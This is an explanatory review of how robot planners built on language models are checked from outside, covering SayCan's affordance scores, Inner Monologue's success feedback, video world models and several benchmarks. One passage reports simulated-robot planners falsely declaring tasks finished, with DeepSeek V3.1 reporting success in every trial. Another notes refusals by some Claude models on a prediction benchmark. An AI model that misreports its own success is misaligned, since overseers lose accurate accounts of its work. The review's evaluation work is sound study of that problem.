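# External checks on language-model planners: affordances, success detectors and verifiers

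## Why a planner's own forecast of success needs an outside check

A large language model can act as a robot's planner, turning a request in ordinary words into actions. It either chooses one action at a time or writes the whole plan at once. The actions come from a fixed set of skills, which are short behaviours the robot can already execute, such as "pick up the sponge". The planner works in text, but the skills rely on motors and cameras, so a plan that reads well can still fail when the robot carries it out. An external check is a component that judges success separately from the planner. Some checks estimate whether an action will work before the robot tries it, some examine the result afterward, and some test a complete plan against written rules.

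Suppose a kitchen robot's owner asks it for an apple. Its skills include "open the fridge", "pick up the apple" and "bring it to the owner". Each skill has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can work, and effects, the facts it changes. "Pick up the apple" requires an empty gripper and an apple within reach, and its effect is that the gripper holds the apple. A plan works only if every step's preconditions hold when the robot reaches it, which usually depends on the effects of earlier steps.

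Suppose the apple is in a closed fridge and the planner calls "pick up the apple" without first opening the door. This is a planning failure, because even a better grasp would not have worked. If the fridge is open and the planner calls the right skill, but the apple slips out of the gripper, that is an execution failure. Retrying the grasp makes sense after a slip, but not while the door is closed. Both failures leave the gripper empty, so a check of the gripper alone can detect a failure but not identify which kind it was.

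External checks also make mistakes. In a false accept, the check passes a failed action or a wrong plan, so the robot might return to its owner with nothing in its hand. In a false reject, the check reports a failure where there was none. For example, if an arm blocks the camera's view of an apple in the gripper, the robot might put the apple down and start over.

A plan contains a forecast even if it states no probabilities. In the plan "pick up the apple, then bring it to the owner", the second step depends on the first having worked. Researchers can test such forecasts directly by giving a language model a situation and a proposed action, having it write what happens next, and then running the action. The language model is then serving as a world model, a model that predicts the state following an action.

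### Forecasts by language models

*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's predictions with the responses of two text simulators, ALFWorld (household chores) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments), and gives one failed prediction from each. In ALFWorld, the proposed action was to take a soap bottle from a garbage can. The model predicted "You pick up the soapbottle 2 from the garbagecan 1," but the simulator returned "Nothing happens." In ScienceWorld, the action was to connect a light bulb to a switch with a yellow wire. The model predicted a connection, but the simulator returned "No known action matches that input."

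Before each prediction, the model had received records of similar past actions, including a successful pickup of another soap bottle from a shelf and a successful connection between a battery and a bulb. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the records came from the right domain, but the model missed a subtle condition for running this particular command. In the terms of the apple robot example, it predicted the effect of a skill whose preconditions did not hold.

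These two cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how often this happens. In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues also report the model's confidence over 34,150 ALFWorld predictions, computed from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. The mean confidence was 0.99, while the word overlap between prediction and outcome averaged 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the confidence is a poor estimate of the chance that a prediction is right. Zhang and colleagues use it only to rank predictions, where it is of some use. The more confident of two predictions was also the better one in 66% of comparable pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

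Bad forecasts may also cost tasks. With GPT-5.4-mini as the agent, in one of the two agent designs tested, 49% of ALFWorld tasks succeeded with no world model at all. The figure was 42% and 39% when the agent received predictions from two earlier world-model methods. (There were only 134 tasks, so gaps of this size are suggestive and no more.)

*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) is a wider test. It gave 20 models the history of an interaction and a final action, asked them to predict the environment's next response, and compared their predictions with the response recorded when the action was executed. The 1,632 items cover code, business software, games, mathematics and science, and dialogue, but not robots. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 49.57% right and the runner-up 28.13%. Accuracy averaged 43.49% when the action changed nothing and 5.10% when it changed things that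 it did not name. These averages are lowered by refusals from four Claude models, which count as failures. Actions in a kitchen often change things they do not name. For example, a robot that moves a tray also moves the apple lying on it, even if the command mentions only the tray.

*GlobeBench*, however, does not show a general tilt towards predicting success. The models scored 53.16% on items that ended in an error or a blocked action and 16.16% on items where the action went through. Most of that gap arises because the error items are short and easy, and it shrinks to 4.57 points among items that Saban and colleagues built from the same templates. The safer reading is that language models often predict the next state wrongly, but only some of those errors are imagined successes.

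Training on the right data can make language models much better at predicting what an action will do. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that open models trained on recorded transitions reached 99% accuracy at predicting the next state in ALFWorld and 98% in ScienceWorld. With prompting alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 57% in ScienceWorld, or 73% after three worked examples. A survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), counts the gap between prompted and fine-tuned world models among the most consistent findings in the field. Language models' forecasts are therefore not inherently unreliable, but the high scores come from regular, closed environments with plenty of recorded transitions. On StableToolBench, a benchmark of software tools, the trained models reached an F1 of only 49%. A general-purpose planner in an unfamiliar kitchen has no such record to learn from.

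Another approach is to ask the model directly for its probability of success, without having it predict the next state. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) did this for 1,140 Python tasks, before any attempt, with models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. All of them overestimated their success rates. The experiment excluded step-by-step reasoning because a reasoning model could have solved the task before giving its estimate. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested agents on longer coding tasks, where the true success rates were 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 27% for Opus 4.5 and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro. All three overestimated their success before the work, after it, and in an adversarial review of the finished result. Those models are now well behind the best, and their successors may be better calibrated.

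In *From Language to Action* (2026), the case closest to the apple robot, language models planned for a simulated robot and declared when they had finished. The simulator's record of the world determined whether the task was done. Every model that failed any trials also falsely reported success, and DeepSeek V3.1 reported success in every trial. Claude was the only model that never failed, so the experiment could not show what it would have reported after a failure.

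If a planner always overestimates its chance of success by the same amount, an engineer could subtract the excess. A forecast that is the same for attempts that will succeed and attempts that will fail is a much worse problem. The usual measure of how well a forecast separates the two is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 means the forecast does not separate them at all.

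*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measured how well two small untrained agents in ALFWorld forecast their own success. Early confidence separated tasks that tended to go well from those that did not, with an AUROC of about 0.83. But among runs of the same task, the AUROC of first-step confidence was 0.53 for one agent and 0.40 for the other. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, since much of what decides a run has yet to happen at the first step. Over all steps, the AUROC of the agents' confidence rose to about 0.65, but a baseline that used only the number of steps so far did better, at 0.75 and 0.68.

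### Optimism and failure insensitivity in video models

The same two faults also appear in video world models, which take camera images and a robot's motor commands (or a written instruction) and predict video of what happens next. These are not language models and do not write plans, but developers use their predictions to choose between actions and to judge robots without running them. Many of them learned from robot data, so a lack of physical experience cannot fully explain over-predicted success.

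Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two faults in *World Models Dream of Success*. Optimism means predicting success for actions that fail. Failure insensitivity means making similar predictions for actions that succeed and actions that fail. Suppose a model gives the apple robot's firm grasp a value of 0.6, and gives the same value to a grasp with half the force, which will drop the apple. Lowering both values to 0.3 removes the optimism, but the values still don't help the robot choose a grasp.

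To measure this, Xu and colleagues took successful demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and altered the actions, for instance by weakening the grip or opening the gripper early. They then ran each altered version to see whether it really failed. For a starting situation $x$, a succeeding action sequence $a^+$ and a failing one $a^-$, the model outputs a value $V(x,a)$. Optimism is the share of failing sequences with $V(x,a^-) > 0.5$. Sensitivity is the average gap

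$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[V(x_i,a_i^+) - V(x_i,a_i^-)\right].$$

A model can evidently be good at a task without being able to forecast which attempts will fail. The released version of Cosmos Policy, which predicts actions, images and values together, completed 98.4% of the LIBERO-Goal trials when it controlled the robot. But its average predicted value on those tasks was 0.603 for actions that succeeded and 0.601 for actions that failed, and its AUROC was 0.497, where 0.5 is chance. It also showed 79% optimism over 484 verified failures.

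On LIBERO-10, another group of tasks, optimism was only 2.5%, which looks like a cure until one sees that 99.7% of the successful sequences also scored 0.5 or less. As a check, this model would have produced almost nothing but false rejects. Part of the reason may lie in the scale. The training discounts a success by 0.99 for each remaining step, so even a certain success falls below 0.5 once it is more than about 69 steps away. (Xu and colleagues do not treat the values as calibrated probabilities either.)

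Xu and colleagues give a short argument for why a model might ignore the action. Suppose the training data contain only one action for each situation, $a = \pi(x)$. Then for any predictor $f(x,a)$, the predictor $h(x) = f(x,\pi(x))$ fits the data equally well using only the situation, so training does not penalise the model for ignoring the action. If the data also contain pairs with the same situation, different actions and opposite outcomes, a predictor that sees only the situation incurs a loss of at least $2\log 2$ on each pair, and one that uses the action can do better. The argument shows that the data can allow a model to ignore the action, but it does not prove that any particular network does so for this reason.

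Xu and colleagues therefore retrained the model on altered actions with verified outcomes, which partly corrected the problem. On LIBERO-Goal, optimism fell to 30%, the gap grew to 0.282 and AUROC rose to 0.743, which means the model still ranks a failure above a success about one time in four. But the retrained model also scored 38% of successful sequences as failures, compared with 31% for a model given the same amount of extra training on ordinary data.

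*MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 configurations of video-predicting models for optimism. Some received altered motor commands, and others received a written description of the failure. One prompt has a robot try to pick up a red apple "using only 0.1 newton of grip force". In the clearest example, a model named Wan 2.2 received a description of a robot trying and failing to lift a milk carton. Its video shows the robot grasping the carton and lifting it cleanly, with no visual flaw to reveal the error.

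Yang and colleagues score each configuration on failure preservation, the percentage of failure-inducing inputs for which the predicted video does not revert to the successful outcome. Scores ranged from 12.8% to 87.2%, and nine of the twelve configurations scored below 50%. More training on robot demonstrations, most of them successful, lowered failure preservation. For the smaller DreamDojo model, it fell from 48.7% to 23.1%, while task completion under normal commands rose from 14% to 92%.

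Wan 2.1's top score probably overstates how good the model is. Yang and colleagues show a case in which it could not depict the task succeeding even under normal instructions, so it could not falsely depict success either. An automatic judge produced all these scores and agreed with human annotators on about 88% of test videos, so small differences between models mean little.

### Three moments for an outside check

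A check can take place before, during or after an action, or it can cover the whole plan. The available evidence and the assumptions behind the verdict differ in each case.

Before the robot moves, a check can use the current camera image and the name of a skill to produce an affordance score, an estimate of the probability that the skill will succeed from the current state. The score can come from a value function, which is a learned estimate of future reward. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discounting, that estimate is a probability of success. The score is still a forecast, but it is external to the planner because it can be learned from a robot's attempts at the skill, while the planner's expectation comes mostly from text. If the apple is behind a closed fridge door, "pick up the apple" should get a low score and "open the fridge" a high one. The designer has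 to trust that the training attempts resemble the present kitchen and include enough failures. Otherwise, the score may be as insensitive as the values Xu and colleagues measured. Because the score is computed before the robot acts, it also can't detect a slip during execution.

A success detector can judge, during or after an action, whether the action or the whole task succeeded. It relies on observations such as images, video or gripper readings. In a simulator, the check can read the true state of the world directly, as in *From Language to Action*. In a real kitchen, it depends on the sensors capturing the outcome and the detector interpreting their readings correctly. Judging early leaves time to stop before an apple hits the floor, but the evidence is incomplete. The full effect is visible only at the end, when the damage may already be done. Even a detector that is usually right can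 be wrong somewhere in a long task, because it can err at every step.

A whole plan can go through a check before the robot carries out any of it. A verifier is a program that takes the plan, a description of the starting state and a set of explicit rules, often in PDDL, a standard language for describing actions by their preconditions and effects. It confirms that the first step's preconditions hold, applies that step's effects to its description of the kitchen, and goes on to the next step until it reaches the goal or finds a step that cannot run. This catches the missing "open the fridge" wherever it falls in the plan. (Asking the planner to criticise its own plan is not an outside check in this sense, since the same model supplies both the plan and the verdict.)

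A sound verifier never accepts a plan that is wrong under its own model, but it doesn't check that model against the actual kitchen. The designer must therefore trust both the rules and the starting description. If the description lists the fridge as open but somebody has since closed it, a sound verifier will accept a plan that ends with the robot's gripper against the door.

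## SayCan and affordance scores before each action

SayCan is an early and widely adopted planner that gets an affordance score for every skill before the robot moves. Researchers at Google and Everyday Robots built it for a one-armed kitchen robot. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) motivates it with the example of a spilled drink. A language model asked for help may suggest a vacuum cleaner, even if the kitchen has none or the robot can't use one. SayCan prevents this by having the language model choose only from a list of the robot's own skills. But that list includes "pick up the apple" even when there is no apple in front of the robot, so SayCan uses the affordance score to estimate whether each skill would work in the current situation.

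### Deriving the rule

SayCan's language model scores skill descriptions instead of writing a plan freely. Its prompt contains the instruction $i$ and the start of an answer ("I would: 1."). The language score for a skill $\pi$ is $p(\ell_\pi \mid i)$, the probability that the model gives to the skill's description $\ell_\pi$ as the next piece of text. The affordance score is $p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)$, the probability that the skill completes successfully, an event written $c_\pi$, given the current state $s$ and the description.

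What the robot needs is the probability that running the skill will make progress on the instruction. That probability splits according to whether the skill succeeds:

$$p(\text{progress}) = p(\text{progress} \mid \text{success})\,p(\text{success}) + p(\text{progress} \mid \text{failure})\,p(\text{failure}).$$

Ahn and colleagues assume that a successful skill makes progress with a probability given by its language score, and that a failed skill makes no progress at all. The second term is then zero, which leaves

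$$p(\text{progress} \mid i, s, \ell_\pi) \propto p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i).$$

The robot runs the skill for which this product is largest. (Proportionality is enough here, since a factor shared by all skills doesn't change their order.)

The assumption that a failed skill simply makes no progress is convenient but not quite true. A failed grasp can knock the apple off the counter, which is worse than no progress. The rule can't account for this, so two skills with the same product of scores rank equally even if one fails harmlessly and the other breaks a glass.

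The language score is also only a rough estimate of the probability that a skill is the right one, because it is the probability of a string of text and so depends on wording. Ahn and colleagues found that a misspelling or the wrong choice of "a" or "an" in a skill's name could cause problems, and that a prompt with too many examples about apples distorted the scores for apples.

Because SayCan multiplies the two scores, it can still choose an action with a low affordance score if the language score is high enough. Suppose "pick up the apple" has a language score of 0.9 and an affordance score of 0.1, while "find an apple" has 0.08 and 1.0. The products are 0.09 and 0.08, so the robot tries a grasp that has a one in ten chance of working.

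### The loop

Algorithm 1 in the paper applies the rule again and again:

1. For each skill, compute the language score, given the instruction and the descriptions of all skills chosen so far.
2. For each skill, compute the affordance score from the current state.
3. Multiply the two scores and choose the skill with the largest product.
4. Execute that skill, observe the new state, and append the skill's description to the history.
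5. Repeat until the chosen item is "done".

Step 4 appends the description whether or not the skill worked, so the prompt lists failed attempts as if they were completed steps of the plan. The new state affects the next round only through the affordance scores of the next candidates.

### Where the affordance scores come from

For picking up objects, the affordance score comes from a value function that Ahn and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. Three people watched a video of each attempt, and the reward was 1 if at least two of them judged it a success and 0 otherwise. A single network covers all the pick skills and takes the skill's description as an input. Its output $Q(s,a)$ lies between 0 and 1 and rates an arm movement $a$ in state $s$. The value of the state, $v(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$, is the highest rating found by searching over movements.

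Most of this training happened in a simulator, and a second network made the simulated camera images look more realistic. The training also sampled episodes so that successes made up roughly half the data for each skill, which should guard against the insensitivity to failure that Xu and colleagues measured in video models.

However, one network moves the arm and another supplies the score. Ahn and colleagues had a better success rate with controllers that imitate human demonstrations, so they used those for the movements and kept the reinforcement-learning network for its values. The pick score therefore estimates how well one controller would do, but it is applied to another controller trained on the same skill. It may still rank situations correctly, since an apple in view is better than no apple for either controller, but there is less reason to trust it as a probability.

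The raw values did not work as probabilities anyway. Ahn and colleagues noticed that $v$ bottomed out at about 0.2 when a pick was impossible and peaked at about 0.5 when it was successful, so they rescaled it by hand:

$$\text{pick score} = \mathrm{clamp}\!\left(\frac{v - 0.2}{0.3},\, 0,\, 1\right),$$

where the clamp turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1. A raw value of 0.5 becomes a score of 1.0, which can't mean that such picks always work.

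The other skills have no learned score at all:

- **Navigation** gets a score based on the distance $d$ to the target in metres, with constants of 0 and 100. The natural reading is $1 - d/100$, so a counter 5 metres away would score 0.95. Within one kitchen, this barely separates one destination from another. The experiments also assumed that the robot already knew where the objects were.
- **Placing** gets a fixed score of 1.0. Ahn and colleagues explain that the language model is good enough at putting "put down" after "pick up". The same appendix also describes the place score as based on the state of the gripper, which doesn't fit with a constant.
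- **Terminating** gets 0.1, so that "done" can win when nothing else is feasible but rarely wins otherwise.

In the system that Ahn and colleagues tested, only one family of skills used a trained estimate of success. The other skills relied on a mixture of simple rules and the language model.

### An apple, with invented numbers

Suppose the owner asks for an apple, the apple is on a counter 5 metres away, and the robot can't see it yet. The raw value for "pick up the apple" is 0.23, which the rescaling turns into $(0.23 - 0.2)/0.3 = 0.1$. The numbers in this example are made up, except the constants in the scoring rules.

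| Skill | Language score | Affordance score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the apple | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
| find an apple | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| put down the apple | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.020 |
| done | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

Using language scores alone, the robot would close its gripper on empty air. With the affordance scores included, "find an apple" has the highest product by a wide margin, and the robot drives to the counter. The apple is in view there, so $v$ rises to 0.47 and the pick score becomes 0.9. Multiplying that by the language score of 0.70 gives "pick up the apple" the highest product, 0.63.

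If the apple slips out of the gripper and stays on the counter, the history still reads "1. find an apple, 2. pick up the apple", just as it would after a successful grasp. The language model gives 0.80 to "bring it to you" and 0.04 to a second "pick up the apple". Bringing only requires driving, so its affordance score is 0.95 and its product is 0.76. The affordance score for picking up the apple is still 0.9, which is correct because the robot can still pick it up. But the product is only 0.036, and even a perfect affordance score would raise it only to 0.04. The robot therefore drives to its owner with an empty gripper, opens it (placing always has an affordance score of 1.0), and finishes with "done".

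If the place score did depend on the gripper, "put down the apple" would score low at this point. The low score would come too late to stop the trip, and it still wouldn't correct the history.

Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that SayCan can't easily deal with "situations where individual skills fail despite reporting a high value", and suggest that a suitable prompt might lead the language model to correct itself. Inner Monologue, a follow-up from the same year, instead adds feedback after each action and tests SayCan under deliberate disturbance.

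### Results on 101 instructions

The main test used 101 instructions, 15 kinds of object and PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. It took place in a mock kitchen, where the robot's skills had been trained, and in a real office kitchen. Three raters judged by majority vote whether the chosen skills could fulfil the instruction (planning success) and whether the robot did what was asked (execution success). Ahn and colleagues also tested two versions without the value functions. One always chose the skill with the highest language score. The other let the model write its steps freely and matched each one to the skill with the most similar description.

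| System | Planned, all 101 | Executed, all 101 | Planned, 11 embodiment instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan, mock kitchen | 84% | 74% | 64% |
| SayCan, real kitchen | 81% | 60% | 64% |
| Highest language score only | 67% | not reported | 18% |
| Generated text, nearest skill | 74% | not reported | 36% |

Ahn and colleagues claim in their introduction that grounding the language model in affordances "nearly doubles the performance over the non-grounded baselines". The table doesn't support that for PaLM. Its planning success with affordance scores was 1.25 times what it was when choosing the highest language score, and 1.14 times what it was with generated text. Compared with choosing the highest language score, adding value functions roughly halved the planning errors, from 33% to 16%. The claim is closer to true for FLAN, an older and smaller language model, which planned 43% of the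 instructions correctly with generated text and 70% with affordance scores. The PaLM results were added in a revision, so the phrase may be left over from the first version. Compared with generated text, affordance scores added 27 points to FLAN's planning success and 10 to PaLM's, which suggests that they matter less overall as language models improve.

The embodiment instructions are an exception to this because they repeat a request from different starting points. For instance, the robot has to put a can of coke on the far counter starting at the table, at the table with the can already in its gripper, or at the counter with the can. The right first step differs each time, but SayCan's language model receives no picture or description of the scene. The value functions are its only source of information about the current state, so without them planning success falls from 64% to 18%, or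 from seven of the 11 instructions to two. PaLM and FLAN both reached exactly 64% with affordance scores, so the better language model didn't help here, and Ahn and colleagues attribute the remaining failures mostly to wrong affordance scores.

This also means the ablation doesn't isolate the benefit of forecasting success. Some of the gain must come from information about what is in front of the robot, which a planner with camera input could get in other ways.

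The language model caused 65% of the planning errors, and the affordance scores caused 35%. On long tasks, the robot usually erred by stopping early, for example after bringing one of two objects, even though the score for terminating was only 0.1. These error percentages exclude execution failures, which account for the gap between planning and execution success rates: 10 points in the mock kitchen and 21 in the real one. The clearest example is a family of 15 instructions that spelled out the steps, such as "pick up the apple and move it to the trash". The robot planned 93% of them correctly in both kitchens but executed 87% in the mock kitchen and 47% in the real one.

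In an extra experiment with drawers, Ahn and colleagues used no value function for the drawer skills. Instead, they applied a rule that every drawer skill is possible if the robot is next to the drawer. Over 21 requests, planning success was 100% and execution success was 33%. The robot often failed to open the drawer wide enough or to close it completely. The rule was correct that the robot could attempt the skill, but it was little use for predicting whether the attempt would succeed.

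### What it cost

The skills took a lot of work to train. Over 11 months, Ahn and colleagues collected 68,000 demonstrations from people steering 10 robots with virtual-reality controllers. The robots also practised on their own for 276,000 episodes, of which only 12,000 (about 4%) were successful and clean enough to use. Raters judged success and also flagged episodes that were unsafe, disturbed other objects or had impossible instructions. Training the imitation controller took about 27 hours on 16 of Google's TPUv3 chips.

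Most of this would have been necessary even without affordance scores, because the robot needs skills to do anything. The value functions added the reinforcement learning, which took about 100 hours on 16 TPUv3 chips, with 3,000 processors generating episodes and another 3,000 computing training targets. They also needed full-size camera images, whereas half-size ones were enough for the imitation controller.

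Scoring also takes computation at every step, because SayCan scores all its skills, including the irrelevant ones. Finding, picking up and putting down 15 objects and driving to 5 locations makes 50 skills, so a nine-step plan would need about 450 language scores and as many affordance scores. The distance rule takes almost no computation, but each pick score requires a search over arm movements. A longer list of skills lets the robot handle more requests but slows every step. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, skill selection still can't support tasks that need a skill outside the library.

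### Refusals instead of scores

Some later planners keep the check before the action but drop the graded score. In Agarwal, Curtis and colleagues (2026), in *FEIJOA*, a language model (Gemini 3.8 Flash) proposes a single call, such as navigating to a teddy bear in order to pick it up, and ordinary geometry determines whether the robot can attempt it. The program samples places where the robot could stand, $\mathcal{B}$, and keeps

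$$\widehat{\mathcal{B}} = \{\, b \in \mathcal{B} : F(b) = 1 \text{ and } R(b, \hat{p}) = 1 \,\},$$

where $F(b) = 1$ means that the robot's body fits there without a collision and $R(b, \hat{p}) = 1$ means that it can reach the target's estimated position $\hat{p}$ from there. If no place is left, the call fails and the planner receives the reason in words.

Unlike in SayCan, the language model's confidence can't override the check, and the planner receives the reason its proposal failed, which helps it choose another target. Agarwal and colleagues tested this feedback with three teddy bears, two of them out of reach. The robot ended up at a workable position in all five trials with the check, compared with one trial in five without it.

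The full system, on a four-legged Spot robot with an arm, completed 35 of 50 real tasks. It also checks the result after each skill, so this success rate doesn't measure the effect of the geometric check alone. An average trial took 5.2 minutes, with 41% of the time spent waiting for the language model, and cost $0.58 in language-model fees. Thirteen of the 15 failures came from the robot's physical skills, and a reachability check can do little to prevent those.

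In *Instruction-Augmented Long-Horizon Planning*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) split an action's probability of success into whether the action is feasible and how likely it is to work if it is feasible. SayCan's pick score is meant to cover both in one number. Wang and colleagues address only feasibility, using six yes-or-no facts such as whether a path to the object exists and whether the arm can reach it. They determine these facts with pathfinding, object detection and a grasp-proposal network, so they don't need to train a value function for each skill.

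They report an average success rate above 80% on long real-world tasks, but elsewhere in the paper they call a figure of over 80% "planning accuracy", which is a weaker claim. Their system also assumes that the robot has reached its target once it has executed a move, so for navigation it has the same gap as SayCan's history.

*Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (Ramesh and Huang, 2026) combines hard checks with graded scores to choose among whole robot plans. The system first discards any plan that fails a hard check, for example because the arm can't reach a required position. It then ranks the remaining plans by a weighted sum of the logarithms of their graded scores, with a separate language model setting the weights for each task. SayCan's rule is a special case of such a sum with equal weights, since maximising the product of its two scores is the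 same as maximising $\log p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi) + \log p(\ell_\pi \mid i)$.

Replacing the weights with equal ones did not change the joint score for success and safety on 15 simulated scenes, with plans from four different models. A simpler rule, choosing the plan that best satisfies the preconditions of its steps, matched the full system for three of the models and beat it for the fourth, 0.87 to 0.73. That is a difference of two scenes, and one of the models produced identical plans in 13 of the 15 scenes, so there was often nothing to choose between. The test also judged plans symbolically, without physical execution. Still, it is some evidence that effort is better spent on improving the feasibility check than on tuning how it combines with everything else.

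A feasible action can also be a bad idea. *ConceptBot* (Leanza, Moroncelli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of putting food in a fragile bowl, which a SayCan-style planner does because the request and the affordance both favor it. ConceptBot looks up the objects in a public database of common-sense facts, labels them as fragile, toxic and so on, and adds these labels to language-model scoring with affordance constraints. On tasks with a hidden risk, it scored 76% and SayCan scored 15%. The comparison may be unfair, though, because the public version of SayCan replaces the trained value functions with an object detector. If Leanza and colleagues ran that version, the result doesn't apply to trained affordance scores.

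### Looking further than the next skill

SayCan's affordance score covers one skill from the current state, so it can't show that a skill will work now but cause trouble later. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) gives an example in which people operating a robot put a towel into a container and then tried to close the lid. The lid closed in 18 of 20 trials when they folded the towel first, and in 3 of 20 when they didn't. Putting in an unfolded towel is feasible, so a one-step score gives no reason to fold it. The paper's system learns success probabilities for sequences of subgoals from both successful and failed trials, and it abandons unpromising sequences before the robot moves.

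In probability terms, the fix is to condition on the rest of the plan. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a planner that builds a sequence of skills $\psi_1, \psi_2, \dots$ before executing it. The feasibility score for step $t$ is

$$p(r_t \mid i, s_1, \psi_{1:t}, r_{1:t-1}),$$

the probability that the step succeeds given the starting state, the skills planned so far and the success of all the earlier ones. SayCan can use the observed state instead, because it decides again after each action. The price of planning ahead is that the state at step $t$ is itself a prediction.

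*τ0-VLA* (Cai, Cai et al., 2026) makes that prediction with images. When the planner has low confidence in its next subtask, it proposes several alternatives. A world model generates the camera image each would produce, and a value model scores the image for progress on the task. The system then repeats this from the best generated images, so it can compare sequences of subtasks as well as single ones. On a real robot, success rose from 5 to 7 out of 10 trials at making milk tea, from 6 to 9 at arranging books and from 5 to 7 at cleaning a room. Better choices of subtask are the likely cause, since the low-level controller stayed the same, but with only ten trials per task the gains could easily be due to chance.

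The imagined images in τ0-VLA can again be too optimistic, because its world model receives the subtask as text, without the motor commands that will carry it out. The model can show that shelving a certain book now would leave the wrong arrangement, but it has little basis for predicting that the gripper will drop the book. It should therefore help much more with planning failures than with execution failures.

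Value functions that guide a search can also fail to distinguish between options. In *V-VLAPS*, Ren, Salamatian and colleagues (2026) trained a small value function on recorded attempts by a robot controller and used it to guide a search over actions in five groups of simulated tasks. Overall, the search did no better with the value function than without it. In many of the hard cases, the search ran out of time at the first decision, where the predicted values were almost the same for every option.

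## Inner Monologue and feedback after each action

SayCan's language model receives no report when a skill fails. In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) add a written report of the outcome to the prompt. They tested this on SayCan's kitchen robot and in two tabletop setups, one simulated and one real. The language models needed no extra training, because worked examples in the prompt showed them the format of the reports and how to respond.

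### The loop

When the robot finishes a skill, another component judges the result and describes it in text, such as "success: no". The program appends this text to the prompt, and the planner uses the longer prompt to choose the next skill. After a failure, it can repeat the skill or switch to a different one. In one version, it can also ask a person a question.

Success feedback is a yes-or-no verdict from a success detector on whether the last skill worked. Passive scene description gives the planner information it didn't ask for, usually a list of visible objects. Active scene description answers the planner's questions, such as what food is on the table. A vision model could answer these questions, but people always did in these experiments. Huang and colleagues give examples of active scene description but no success rates for it. In one example from the prompt, the robot asks whether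 it picked up a Snickers bar that may be too thin for its gripper, so the person who answers is acting as the success detector.

When a success detector reports only "no", the planner can't tell whether the plan was wrong or the robot carried it out badly, but a list of the objects in the scene sometimes helps it tell. For example, if the robot fails to grasp an apple and the apple is still on the list, trying again is reasonable, but if the apple is gone, the planner needs a different plan.

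### A dropped apple

Suppose the apple slips out of the gripper and lands back on the counter, as in the SayCan example. In the kitchen version of Inner Monologue, the history might grow like this:

| Skill chosen | What happens | Line added to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| find an apple | The robot drives to the counter | 1. find an apple |
| pick up the apple | The apple slips | 2. pick up the apple (success: no; scene: apple, sponge) |
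| pick up the apple | The gripper holds it | 3. pick up the apple |
| bring it to you | The robot drives to its owner | 4. bring it to you |
| put down the apple | The owner has the apple | 5. put down the apple |

The kitchen version keeps SayCan's scoring rule, and the report changes the language scores. Without a report, the invented language scores after the slip were 0.80 for "bring it to you" and 0.04 for a second "pick up the apple". If the report "success: no" changes them to 0.10 and 0.70, and the affordance scores stay at 0.95 and 0.90, the products become 0.095 and 0.63, so the robot tries the grasp again.

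The worked examples in the prompt include several retries of this kind. They also show the robot switching to a different object. When asked for a fruit, it fails to find an orange, receives a list that includes an apple, and picks up the apple. The planner therefore has examples of both retrying and switching to imitate.

### Simulated blocks

The simulation used an arm, up to four blocks, up to three bowls, and a small InstructGPT model (1.3 billion parameters) as the planner. Huang and colleagues ran 50 episodes of each task and added noise to the camera image, the arm's choice of position and the final placement. A script read the blocks' true positions and reported success if the block was within 4 cm of its target and, when the target was an object, above it.

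| Task | Object list only | With success feedback | With list of achieved subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| Stack all blocks | 4% | 10% | 26% |
| All blocks to one corner or side | 30% | 28% | 30% |
| All blocks in one bowl | 52% | 46% | 56% |
| Blocks in different corners | 20% | 20% | 26% |
| Blocks in matching bowls | 56% | 70% | 82% |
| Blocks in mismatched bowls | 62% | 76% | 86% |
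| Stack all blocks in a corner or on a side | 0% | 4% | 6% |

Success feedback helped most when each block had to go to a bowl of a particular colour. It did not help on the corner tasks, and the single-bowl task scored 6 points lower with it. The average over all eight tasks rose only from 38% to 43%, and with 50 episodes per task, chance could account for most of the differences on individual tasks.

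Stacking shows why a verdict on the last action may not be enough. If the third block knocks over the tower, the report on that action is correct, but the earlier reports of success are still in the prompt and no longer describe the table. A list of the subgoals that hold right now doesn't have this problem, and with it stacking rose to 26%. (In this version, the planner also wrote out some reasoning before acting, so the list may not deserve all the credit.)

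A trained controller with no language-model planner completed the single-bowl task in 94% of episodes when it could keep trying until a perfect check stopped it. It had been trained on that task, and it scored 0% on all four tasks it had not been trained on. Still, the noise alone can't explain why the planner reached only 46% with success feedback.

### A real tabletop

In the tabletop experiment, Huang and colleagues ran each method 10 times on each of two tasks with a real robot arm. In the first task, the arm had to finish a three-block tower in which two blocks were already stacked and the upper one hid the lower one from the camera. In the second, it had to sort toy fruit and bottles from a cluttered plate onto two empty ones. MDETR, an off-the-shelf object detector, supplied the object list. The success check compared the object's detected position with the intended one, allowing an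 error of 3 cm for blocks and 10 cm for fruit and bottles, which can roll.

Inner Monologue also added noise to the picking position so that more grasps would fail. The main text gives a standard deviation of 4 mm, but the appendix gives 1.5 cm for stacking and 0.7 cm for sorting, which is a big difference for blocks 4 cm wide.

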